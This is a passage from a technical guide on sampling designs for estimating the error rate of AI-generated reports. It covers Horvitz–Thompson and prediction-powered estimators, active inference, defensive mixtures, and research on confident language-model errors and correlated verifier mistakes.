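where E denotes the average over the population. The first term would remain even if people checked every segment. It drops out when the reviewer only wants the error rate of one finished report, and the variance becomes the sum of (1/π_i − 1) × (y_i − f_i)² over all segments, divided by N². This is the Horvitz–Thompson formula with prediction errors in place of verdicts. Setting every prediction to zero gives back the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Giving every segment the same inclusion probability gives prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023.

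The best inclusion probabilities follow from the variance. Let e_i² be the expected squared prediction error for segment i. A small increase in π_i lowers the variance in proportion to e_i² / π_i². If this value differs between two segments, the reviewer can gain by moving some probability from one to the other. The variance is lowest when the value is the same everywhere, so

π_i is proportional to √E[(y_i − f_i)²]

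up to a maximum of 1. The right-hand side is the root mean squared prediction error. For a calibrated score p it equals √(p(1 − p)), so the rule amounts to Neyman allocation applied to single segments.

Nobody knows the expected errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use substitutes. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model on past data to predict how far off the first one will be. For yes-or-no outcomes, they usually take the more likely answer as the prediction and make the inclusion probability proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability of "yes". This is largest when the model gives both answers equal probability.

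This second substitute works poorly when errors are rare. In the example report, every claim is more likely to be right than wrong, so the prediction is "right" for all of them and corrects nothing. The inclusion probability is then proportional to p, but with these predictions it should be proportional to √p. The table shows the result for Poisson sampling with 100 checks on average.

| Prediction | Probabilities (high, medium, low) | Standard error (points) |
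|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.22, 0.13, 0.06 | 2.3 |
| Calibrated score | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Calibrated score | 0.22, 0.13, 0.06 | 2.1 |
| Inflated score | 0.22, 0.13, 0.06 | 6.2 |
| More likely verdict | 0.49, 0.12, 0.02 | 2.7 |
| More likely verdict | 0.29, 0.11, 0.06 | 2.3 |

Checking items with probabilities proportional to p gives the same standard error as uniform checking without predictions. The two variances are always equal when the scores are calibrated and all below 0.5. Averaging those probabilities with uniform ones, as in the last row, recovers most of the loss, but it is simpler to use the calibrated score as the prediction and make the probabilities proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

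### How much active inference saved

Zrnic and Candès tested their method on data where the answers were already known. Using a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election, they estimated how many people approved of each candidate's political messaging. Their model predicted each person's answer from age, education, party and similar facts. They also estimated how income varies with age in Californian census data, and how a chemical modification of proteins relates to a structural feature that AlphaFold can predict. In each case they compared their method with two kinds of random sample, one that ignored the model and one that used its predictions.

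| Quantity | Labels saved compared with a random sample | Labels saved compared with a random sample plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Income and age | about 80% | over 60% |
| Protein modification and structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

The 90% confidence intervals were about as reliable as intended throughout. For Biden's approval, a plain random sample needed 1,000 answers, a random sample with predictions needed roughly 200, and active inference needed roughly 150, so most of the saving came from the predictions. For income and age, the figures were about 1,000, 500 and 200, so choosing whom to ask mattered much more.

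A reviewer of AI output should expect a smaller saving, because the risk score is much worse at predicting single verdicts than the Pew model was at predicting answers. In the example report, 100 checks with calibrated predictions and the best selection probabilities match about 159 uniform checks without predictions, a saving of 37%. A stratified sample is simpler and gets most of this benefit, and in tests by Liu and colleagues it often did better than active inference.

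Checks directed by a weak model can be worse than random ones. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten answers, active inference could do worse than a random sample that used the same predictions. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this, and active inference then needed about 30–35% fewer answers than the random sample.

### Measures that compare pairs

A reviewer may also want to use the checks to estimate the risk score's AUROC, which compares pairs of segments, so each pair needs its own weight. If the segments were drawn independently, that weight is one divided by the product of their two inclusion probabilities. In the example report, a pair with one high-risk and one low-risk claim would count as 4.5 × 15.8, or about 71 pairs.

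Products of weights vary much more than single weights. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, therefore extend Hájek's idea and divide by the estimated number of pairs. They also show that the best selection probabilities for measures based on pairs differ from those for an average. These probabilities depend on how much a prediction error would change a segment's comparisons with all the others, and even a large error may change them little. A sample that is efficient for estimating the error rate may therefore be inefficient for testing the score, although the weights keep it usable for both.

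### Choosing later checks from earlier verdicts

Retraining after each batch of verdicts lets those verdicts influence which segments people check next, which could bias the estimated error rate. The estimate stays unbiased if the predictions and probabilities for a segment are fixed before its draw and depend only on earlier verdicts, because the weighted correction for that segment then still has the right average given all earlier draws and verdicts.

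Yue and Vance build this into a method called Threadsafe, which draws its sample in waves. They developed it because language models gave misleading answers about online arguments. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked 12% of harmless news comments without the word "you" as toxic, but 51% of those that used it four or more times. Deeper replies contain "you" more often. Haiku's labels therefore show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while human raters' labels show it falling by 0.12 points.

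With a budget of 1,000 human labels, Threadsafe works as follows:

1. It buys 100 labels for a pilot sample spread over different scores and reply depths.
2. It divides the remaining comments at random into four pools, one for each wave.
3. It fits a model to all the labels bought so far and predicts the label of every comment in the next pool.
4. It draws 225 comments from that pool. A comment's probability is higher if its label is hard to predict and if it has a large influence on the final estimate, and part of the sample is uniform.
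5. It repeats the last two steps for the other pools, then adds up the pilot labels, the predictions for all four pools and the weighted corrections.

A label from the first wave can change the probabilities in the second, but only for comments in a different pool. This avoids the bias that Liu and colleagues found when they averaged pilot and later labels. They also found it wasteful to count each pilot label only for its own comment, as Threadsafe does, but Threadsafe also uses the pilot labels to train its model. Yue and Vance prove that the estimated totals are unbiased even if the automatic labeller's scores are based on the true labels and designed to mislead, though such scores can make the estimates less precise.

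Simulated audits tested Threadsafe on seven collections of comments and dialogues that people had already labelled in full. With 250 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.9% of audits on average. The figure for PPI++, a refined form of prediction-powered inference, with uniform sampling was 89.1% on average and only 55% in the worst case. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals for trends such as the effect of reply depth were typically 19% narrower than those from active inference. Using one wave of labelling instead of four made the intervals 30% wider with 250 labels but only 5% wider with 8,000. A thousand labels were typically enough to rule out the rise in Haiku's labels, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no change.

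These gains may not carry over to a plain error rate. Most of the quantities tested were trends, which depend heavily on a few comments that a uniform sample easily misses, whereas every segment counts equally in an error rate. The tests also used at least 250 labels. With 100 checks, the pilot would get only ten, and ten random claims from the example report contain less than one error on average, far too few to train a model. A reviewer with one report and 100 checks would do better to set the probabilities in advance, using verdicts on earlier reports if there are any.

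Active testing, the approach of Kossen and colleagues, updates after every single check. It draws segments one at a time without returning them, so the chance of drawing a particular segment changes at each step. Their estimator, called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), averages the M verdicts after multiplying the m-th one by

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

where q_m is the chance, at that step, of drawing the segment that was drawn. If every remaining segment is equally likely, all the weights are 1. With 100 checks of 1,000 claims, a claim that was four times as likely as average to come first gets a weight of 0.32, and one that was half as likely gets 1.9. A related method, active surrogate estimators, relies on a model's predictions for the whole pool and uses the checks to improve that model. It can be more precise, but it has no weighted correction to remove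 the bias if the model stays wrong. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* combines predictions with such a correction.

### Mistakes in carrying out the plan

Weights cannot correct the error rate from top-risk selection. The 100 riskiest claims were certain to be selected, so each has a weight of 1. With these weights, the Horvitz–Thompson formula gives an error rate of 4% and the Hájek version gives 40%, while the true rate is 8.2%.

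Another common mistake is to save the verdicts without the probabilities. Rerunning the risk model may not reproduce the probabilities, especially if someone has updated it. A claim drawn with probability 0.05 should count as 20 claims, but if the new version of the score implies a probability of 0.2, it will count as five. Before the draw, the program should store each segment's final probability, along with its prediction, the version of the score and the random seed. The final probability can differ from the initial one because scaling the scores to fit the budget can push some values above 1, and those have to be set to 1 and the rest scaled up again.

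Reviewers sometimes replace a segment that is hard to check, for instance because its source is behind a paywall, with the next one on the list. This changes the inclusion probabilities, removes claims that may be wrong more often, and hides the uncertainty about them. It is better to keep the segment and record it as unsettled. If five of the 38 low-risk claims in the example are unsettled, they represent 79 claims. With the same 14 errors among the rest, the estimated error rate is 8.7% if all five are right and 16.6% if all five are wrong.

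A reviewer may also notice an error next to the claim under review. The reviewer should correct it in the report but leave it out of the error-rate estimate, because nobody knows the probability of finding an error this way.

The SURVEYSELECT procedure in SAS, a widely used statistics package, uses the Hanurav-Vijayan algorithm by default to sample with unequal probabilities. In *A cautionary note on the Hanurav-Vijayan sampling algorithm*, Chauvet (2021) proved that with this algorithm the Horvitz–Thompson estimate does not always approach the true value as the sample grows, and he recommends against using the algorithm. A reviewer who can accept a varying number of checks can use Poisson sampling instead, which avoids the problem and takes only a few lines of code.

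## Errors that the risk score rates as safe

Weighting keeps the estimated error rate unbiased even if the risk score is poor, as long as every segment has some chance of selection. Many review systems break this condition on purpose. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains that a system that labels photographs may ask a person to verify a picture only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. Researchers call wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence unknown unknowns. If the risk score measures the model's doubt, these errors get low scores, and a reviewer who looks only at high scores never sees them. The 12 wrong claims in the example report's low-risk stratum are errors of this kind.

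### Why some errors carry no sign of doubt

Token entropy and agreement between samples can miss falsehoods that a model learned in training. These measures are useful because a model that lacks an answer often spreads probability over several. But suppose a model has learned 1911, the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize, as the year of her physics prize. All ten samples then give 1911, so the semantic entropy is zero and the claim has 100% support, just as if it were correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that measured uncertainty can be low when a model's knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date.

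Training can also hide a model's uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that falsehoods persist partly because most tests of language models reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. A model optimised for such tests tends to state its guesses as plainly as its facts, so a report's wording is a poor guide to which claims are guesses.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well common signals detect errors that a model keeps repeating. For each trivia or science question, they collected a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing. They compared each signal's AUROC on these errors with its AUROC on wrong answers that varied between samples. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters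 and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

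The result for semantic entropy is true almost by definition, because hardly any correct answer can score lower than an answer that appears in every sample. Every other signal also did worse, which is more informative. Token probability was often close to chance, and even the probes, which use the model's hidden states, dropped by about 0.06 to 0.18.

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this holds for newer models, any score that compares samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The tests used short answers, and the team did not establish the cause, but it suggests common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

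### Confident errors about facts the model can state

A model sometimes gives a confident wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly when the prompt is different, so the error is not a false belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in seven versions of the Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only factual questions that it answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question in a longer prompt. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and the other told a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about a student who only needs to pass a test.

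When a model now gave a wrong answer, the team measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, the team chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. For the basic Mistral model and the child's prompt, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what most people use, about a fifth had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

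The two prompts often produced the same errors, which suggests that these errors were not just noise. Shared errors made up 7–36% of the combined set, compared with 2–13% for randomly chosen wrong answers. The range of 10–40% does not describe all errors, because the design leaves out false beliefs, since the model first had to answer correctly, and because the team chose prompts that might provoke mistakes.

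A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more natural prompts. With these, models gave wrong answers to 3–14% of the questions they had always answered correctly before, depending on the prompt and the model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". The high-certainty share of these errors was 9–43%, close to the earlier range.

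A reviewer might catch such errors by varying the question rather than repeating it, since ten samples from one prompt can agree on an answer that a different wording would change. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to sort wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded each question in up to 30 ways and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if any variant produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they counted the answer as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

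The team sorted the answers twice, the second time adding an instruction that invited the model to admit when it did not know. It then tested seven published uncertainty-based detectors, giving them only the original question, not the variants.

| Type of wrong answer | Invitation to admit doubt | Share of wrong answers | Average detector score | Missed by detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | 36% | 0.54 | 34% |
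| Semantic illusion | No | 62% | 0.43 | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | 2% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Confabulation | Yes | 4% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Semantic illusion | Yes | 64% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Yes | 32% | 0.57 | 31% |

The detectors worked best on answers where the model could be prompted to express doubt. When it was invited not to answer, it expressed doubt in most cases where it had confabulated. In the 4% that remained, it still asserted a falsehood, and the detectors missed about half of these, a rough figure because the seven detectors differed widely. Without the invitation, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions, so the evidence that persistent errors are harder to detect comes mainly from that 4%.

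A risk score can have a high AUROC over all wrong answers and still perform weakly on those the system states confidently. A designer testing the score should therefore calculate its AUROC separately for these errors. About ten rewordings per question were enough to sort the answers stably.

### Errors that a verifier repeats

A verifier adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even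 from different companies. When the study used one model's answers to grade other models, wrong answers that matched the grader's own mistakes were marked correct, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader.

Other models may be especially likely to repeat a model's most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two programs that judge texts against written criteria and return only probabilities. It compared the programs' verdicts with those of three language models and with human judgments on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The language models' verdicts repeated the first program's most confident errors 96.0% of the time and the second's 86.5% of the time. Independent errors would have matched only about half the time. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors.

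Sending only uncertain verdicts to a second model therefore improved accuracy only slightly, by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human judgments to choose which verdicts to pass on. However, some of the verdicts counted as shared errors may be correct. On criteria with graded levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that were not in the written criteria.

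Adding more judges does not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. If ρ is this correlation, n judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges, this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, the figure the team reports. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than five. A unanimous vote that a claim is correct is thus much weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that the judges share.

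Other studies show less overlap between models' errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *HACK* reports similarly little overlap between models on facts that both could state. The difference may be partly due to the kind of question. An open question has many possible wrong answers, so two models seldom choose the same one by chance, while a multiple-choice question or a rating scale has only a few. Verifying also differs from answering a question, because a verifier is shown a plausible claim and may accept a falsehood it would never have written.

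In the example report, a verifier that repeated 86–96% of the confident errors would catch at most one or two of the 12. One that repeated a tenth of them could catch about 11, though it might also reject many of the 588 correct low-risk claims. Because the overlap can vary this much, designers have to measure it for their own pair of models, using claims that people have checked.

### Bias from unchecked claims and loss of precision

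Confident errors can harm an estimate in two ways, depending on whether the reviewer samples the low-risk stratum. Suppose the reviewer of the example report assumes that its 600 low-risk claims are correct and checks 35 high-risk claims and 65 medium-risk ones. The expected estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 7.0%. The table compares this plan with the Neyman allocation of 22 high-risk, 40 medium-risk and 38 low-risk checks, for two possible error rates in the low-risk stratum.

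| Low-risk claims wrong | True error rate | Expected estimate, none checked | Standard error (points) | Expected estimate, 38 checked | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 1.2 | 8.2% | 2.1 |
| 6% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 1.2 | 10.6% | 2.8 |

Without low-risk checks, the estimate is too low by 1.2 points in the first case and 3.6 in the second. As with top-risk selection, a reviewer can't learn anything about the unchecked claims from the verdicts. Even a reviewer who checked all 400 high- and medium-risk claims would estimate an error rate of 7.0% in both cases.

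This plan looks better because its standard error is small. In the 2% case, skipping the low-risk claims does give a more accurate estimate. Combining bias and sampling error, the estimate is typically off by 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the plan with 38 low-risk checks. In the 6% case, it is typically off by 3.8 points, compared with 2.8, and the usual 95% interval would contain the true rate in only about one draw in six. The reviewer would need to check some low-risk claims to know which case applies.

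With the 38 checks, the estimate is unbiased in both cases, but the additional confident errors make it less precise. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.8 points, or from 2.2 to 2.9 without the finite-population correction. Very little of this increase comes from putting the checks in the wrong place, since a reviewer who knew about the 6% would make 17, 32 and 51 checks and still have a standard error of 2.7. The rest occurs because verdicts in the low-risk stratum vary more when more of its claims are wrong.

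A poor risk score makes the estimate somewhat less precise if every stratum still gets checks, but it can cause a bias of any size if one stratum gets none. When each segment has its own inclusion probability, a uniform minimum guards against this bias.

An unbiased estimate does not remove the errors from the report. In the 6% case, the 38 checks find on average about two of the 36 wrong low-risk claims, and there is a 9% chance that they find none.

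### Searching for unknown unknowns

Random checks are a slow way to find rare errors. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, give the example of a program that detects hate speech on web pages. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the program is right 95% of the time on each kind of page, a person would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the program had passed as harmless.

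They therefore paid workers to search the web for pages that the program would misjudge. Workers saw the program's classification immediately and earned up to 50 cents per mistake, with higher payments when the program had been more confident. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program classified as hateful, because those were easy to find, so the team split the two kinds of mistake into separate tasks.

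For comparison, the team inspected a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence. The hate speech program had misclassified 27% of the workers' pages, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. A second program, which detected adult content, had misclassified 25% of the workers' pages and 16% of the sampled pages. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

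The errors the workers found also followed patterns. A model trained on some of them could classify the others well, which suggests that the program misjudged whole types of page rather than isolated pages. The same model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found largely different errors.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automates the choice of which items to check among those that a model has classified confidently. The method groups these items by their features and by the model's confidence, and checks one random item from each group. It then picks the group with the best combination of errors found so far and remaining uncertainty, so groups with few checks can still be chosen. As it uses up a group's items, it lowers its estimate of what further checks there will find.

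In one test, the team trained a model to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The model then mistook pale dogs for cats. The search soon focused on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked few white cats, which the model classified well. It did better than checking items at random or starting with those the model was least confident about. However, the researchers had deliberately created the gap in the training data, which made the errors unusually easy to group.

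The method assumes that confident errors occur in clusters and that the available features can describe those clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that if either assumption is false, no search can do better than blind checking. A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), presents a method that relies more on human judgment. It derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then asks people to find examples that contradict the rules.

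These methods only partly carry over to long text. The workers in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web and judge a page quickly, whereas the reviewer of a finished report has a fixed set of claims, some of which take hours to check. The contest is better suited to testing a system before it is used. Experts could request reports on subjects they know well and earn a bonus for each wrong claim that the risk score rates as safe.

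Searching by group could work on a single report if the errors share a cause. Suppose the 600 low-risk claims cite 15 sources, 40 claims each, and all 12 wrong claims cite the same outdated source. A reviewer who checked three random claims per source, 45 in all, would find at least one error about two-thirds of the time and could then check the other claims from that source. If the 12 errors were scattered across the sources, the same 45 checks would find 0.9 errors on average, and finding one would not lead the reviewer to the others. Numbers that an agent copied from the wrong experiment might also cluster.

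Pooling claims from many reports by the same system gives larger groups and more errors to learn from. The designer can group the claims by type, subject or the agent that wrote them. But this grouping won't reveal confident errors that look the same as correct claims on all these features.

### Partial remedies

A second signal can expose confident errors if it draws on different information from the first. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that signals from hidden states detected confabulations better than signals from the answer's wording, which contains no hint of doubt. Even so, Tan and colleagues' probes ranked many self-consistent errors as less risky than correct answers. A verifier with access to sources can catch false beliefs that a probe misses, but it can't catch errors in the sources, and it may accept a number that appears in a source but is attached to the wrong experiment. Even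 methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they flagged in Kim, Gal and colleagues' tests, and other methods corrected almost none.

A designer can test whether a second signal helps by calculating its AUROC using only claims that the first signal rated as safe. These claims should come from random checks of the low-risk stratum. The test needs many checks, because at an error rate of 2%, 500 checks yield only about ten errors.

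A model from a different family can provide such a signal. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and averaged its score with the original probe's, using weights chosen on separate data. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were tested on a different one.

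The size of the second model mattered at least as much as its family. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to the science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 if that model was a Qwen and 0.845 if it was a Llama. With models of about 70 billion parameters, it rose to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. A second model still misses errors that both models learned from the same misleading text, and the results on shared errors suggest that such errors may be common among the most accurate models.

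Experts can also use their knowledge of a field's typical mistakes to choose which claims to check. A pharmacologist might look for doses in the wrong unit, and an economist for figures that a statistical office has since revised. These checks can catch errors that every model makes, but they miss any kind of mistake that the expert does not think of.

Targeted checks alone do not give the error rate of the whole output, because the probability that each claim would be picked is unknown. If an expert picks 20 low-risk claims and finds six wrong, the 30% applies only to those 20. Likewise, the 27% in *Beat the Machine* applies only to the pages that workers chose to submit and is not the program's error rate on the web.

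The reviewer can still use the expert's knowledge to improve the estimate by defining strata with it and drawing claims at random within each stratum. Suppose that, before any checks, the expert lists 60 of the 600 low-risk claims as suspicious. The reviewer makes these a separate stratum and checks a random eight of them and a random 30 of the other 540. The estimate is unbiased whether or not the expert's suspicions are right. If the list contains half of the 36 wrong claims in the 6% case, the standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.5 points, and the reviewer finds about 3.4 confident errors instead of 2.3. If the listed claims are wrong no more often than the others, the standard error stays at about 2.8 points.

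## Keeping a minimum chance of selection for every segment

The estimated error rate stays unbiased as long as every claim has an inclusion probability above zero, but a very small probability can make the estimate extremely noisy. If a wrong claim with an inclusion probability of 0.005 is selected, it counts as 200 wrong claims and adds 20 percentage points to the estimated error rate of a 1,000-claim report.

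A reviewer can prevent such large weights by mixing the risk-based probabilities with a uniform one:

π_i = (1 − a) × r_i + a × u

Here r_i is the risk-based probability of segment i, u is the uniform rate, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the reviewer chooses. The expected number of checks stays the same because both sets of probabilities add up to the budget. No probability can fall below the uniform floor, a × u.

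With a = 0.3 and a uniform rate of 0.1, the claim's probability rises from 0.005 to 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0335. If selected, it now counts as about 30 claims and adds about 3 percentage points to the estimated error rate. In general, one wrong segment can add at most 1/(a × n) to that rate, where n is the number of checks budgeted. For 100 checks and a = 0.3, the limit is 3.3 percentage points, regardless of the report's length.

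### Defensive mixtures

The method comes from importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to estimate something about another. Hesterberg (1995) developed the method in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* while helping a large electric utility decide how much oil to store for the winter. A shortage would be extremely costly but occurred in only about 0.3% of simulated winters, so he simulated bad winters more often and weighted the results to correct for this.

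Sampling only bad winters would have made estimates of ordinary quantities, such as the average stock of oil, very unreliable. Hesterberg avoided this by drawing half of the winters from the original distribution, which he called a defensive mixture. With his best weighting method, the mixture was 238 times as efficient as plain simulation for estimating the expected cost of shortages, and roughly as efficient as plain simulation for most other quantities. Without the mixture, the same weighting method would have been about one-twentieth as efficient as plain simulation for those other quantities.

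He also warned that the usual diagnostics may not reveal the danger, because the sample may contain nothing from the neglected region. In the report of 1,000 claims, suppose an overconfident score leads to inclusion probabilities of 0.40 for high-risk claims, 0.19 for medium-risk claims and 0.005 for low-risk claims. The true standard error of the estimated error rate is 5.1 percentage points, mostly because of the 12 wrong low-risk claims. But 94% of draws include none of those 12, and from such a draw the reviewer typically calculates a standard error of about 1.4 points.

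### Two guarantees

The inclusion probabilities affect the variance of the estimate only through the sum

S = Σ e_i² / π_i, over all segments

Here e_i is the verdict for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the prediction error for a prediction-corrected one.

In the mixture, π_i is at least a × u, so each term of the sum, and therefore the whole sum, is at most 1/a times its value under uniform selection. π_i is also at least (1 − a) × r_i, so the sum is at most 1/(1 − a) times its value under pure risk weighting. Both limits hold however poor the risk score is. With a = 0.3, the limits are 3.3 and 1.4, and with a = 0.5 both are 2.

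The result is usually much better than these limits. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) proves that the variance is a convex function of the shares in the mixture. A mixture of two rules is therefore never worse than the worse of the two, and it can be better than both. With the overconfident score, the standard error is 2.7 points for uniform checking, 5.1 for pure risk weighting, and 2.4 for a mixture of the two with a = 0.3.

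The guarantees apply to the sum S but not strictly to the variance, which for one finished report is proportional to S minus the sum of all the e_i². The difference matters when the risk score is extremely good. If a perfect score selected all 82 wrong claims with certainty, the estimate would have no variance. With a = 0.3, each of them would have a 0.73 probability of selection, and the standard error would be about half a point. Because the original variance is zero, no multiple of it can bound the new variance, but the increase would hardly matter to a reviewer.

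*Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) closed a similar gap in importance sampling with control variates, which are quantities whose true values are already known. In the example, the reviewer knows that the risk-based probabilities of all 1,000 claims add up to 100. If the weighted sample estimates this total as 110, it over-represents claims with high scores, and a regression can adjust the estimated error rate to compensate. He and Owen show that, with the best adjustment, the variance is at most that of the best single rule divided by that rule's share of the mixture.

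Mixtures can also combine several risk scores. If a designer cannot decide between two scores, each score can supply a third of the probability and the uniform rule can supply the rest. S is then at most three times as large as under the best of the three rules, even if the designer does not know which rule is best.

The simplest way to draw the sample is to calculate each π_i and make one Poisson draw. The reviewer can also take fixed numbers of claims from the uniform and risk-based parts, which Hesterberg recommends for simulations because it is more precise. In a finite report, however, both parts may pick the same claim, so the reviewer has to calculate each claim's chance of being picked by at least one part. A checked claim's weight should depend on this total chance, regardless of which part selected it.

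### Choosing the mixture from data

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* sets the mixture automatically. People label an initial batch of items, and the method uses their labels to fit a model that predicts the squared prediction error for every item. It then calculates S from the predicted errors for many mixing shares between 0 and 1, and picks the share with the smallest S.

This step fails if the risk-based probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the predicted squared errors. Pure risk weighting then always looks best, because the calculation assumes that the predictions used to set the probabilities are correct. The method therefore also allows for mistakes in the predictions. For each share, it calculates the largest S that could result if the predictions were off by up to a certain total amount, and it picks the share for which this largest S is smallest.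 Cross-validation, which tests a setting on data held back from the fitting, determines the allowed amount. When the error predictions are poor, this amount is large and the probabilities move towards uniform.

According to the paper's central theorem, the variance in large samples is no higher than under uniform selection or the original risk-based rule. The theorem assumes that the estimated share converges on the best share. The researchers justify this by assuming that predicted errors converge on the true errors, which fails if a score keeps rating some wrong claims as safe. The evidence that the method protects against badly predicted errors therefore comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

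The researchers measure success by effective sample size, the number of uniformly selected labels that would give the same variance. In one simulation, they gave the method error predictions that were half the true size in one region and a quarter too high elsewhere:

| Method, 1,400 labels | Effective sample size | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform selection | 1,400 | – |
| Pure risk weighting | 1,213 | −13.3% |
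| Robust mixture | 1,491 | +6.5% |
| Robust mixture that knows where the predictions are too low | 1,495 | +6.8% |

The robust mixture turned a loss into a small gain. On real survey, census and text-annotation data, it was essentially never worse than uniform selection or pure risk weighting, and sometimes much better than both. All the methods in these tests used predictions to correct the estimate, but none stratified the sample. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a proportional stratified mean usually beat the robust method.

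The method's default mixture also has no fixed minimum probability. It multiplies powers of the two probabilities, r^(1 − a) × u^a, and rescales them to fit the budget. The researchers prefer this geometric mixture because it gave the largest effective sample size on their survey data. But with the overconfident score and a = 0.3, it would give low-risk claims a probability of only about 0.015, less than half what the ordinary mixture gives. A claim whose risk-based probability is zero would stay at zero. A reviewer who wants the guarantee of 1/a needs the ordinary mixture.

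### Evidence for constant rates

Even with a floor, risk-based selection may help less than it seems to. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, studied active inference in which items arrive one at a time and the model is retrained as labels come in. Zrnic and Candès had mixed uncertainty-based and constant selection probabilities in equal parts. Sfyraki and Wang reran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the same post-election survey with other proportions. A constant rate, which does not depend on the model's uncertainty, gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the equal mixture. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and simulated data, the constant rate's intervals were similar in width and often narrower.

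Their theoretical result covers only rules that can learn from earlier items but set each item's probability without using any information about that item. The best such rule converges to a constant rate equal to the budget divided by the number of items. This is unsurprising, since there is no basis for favouring any item if the rule cannot tell them apart. The result does not show that a good risk score is useless, because a risk score describes the current item.

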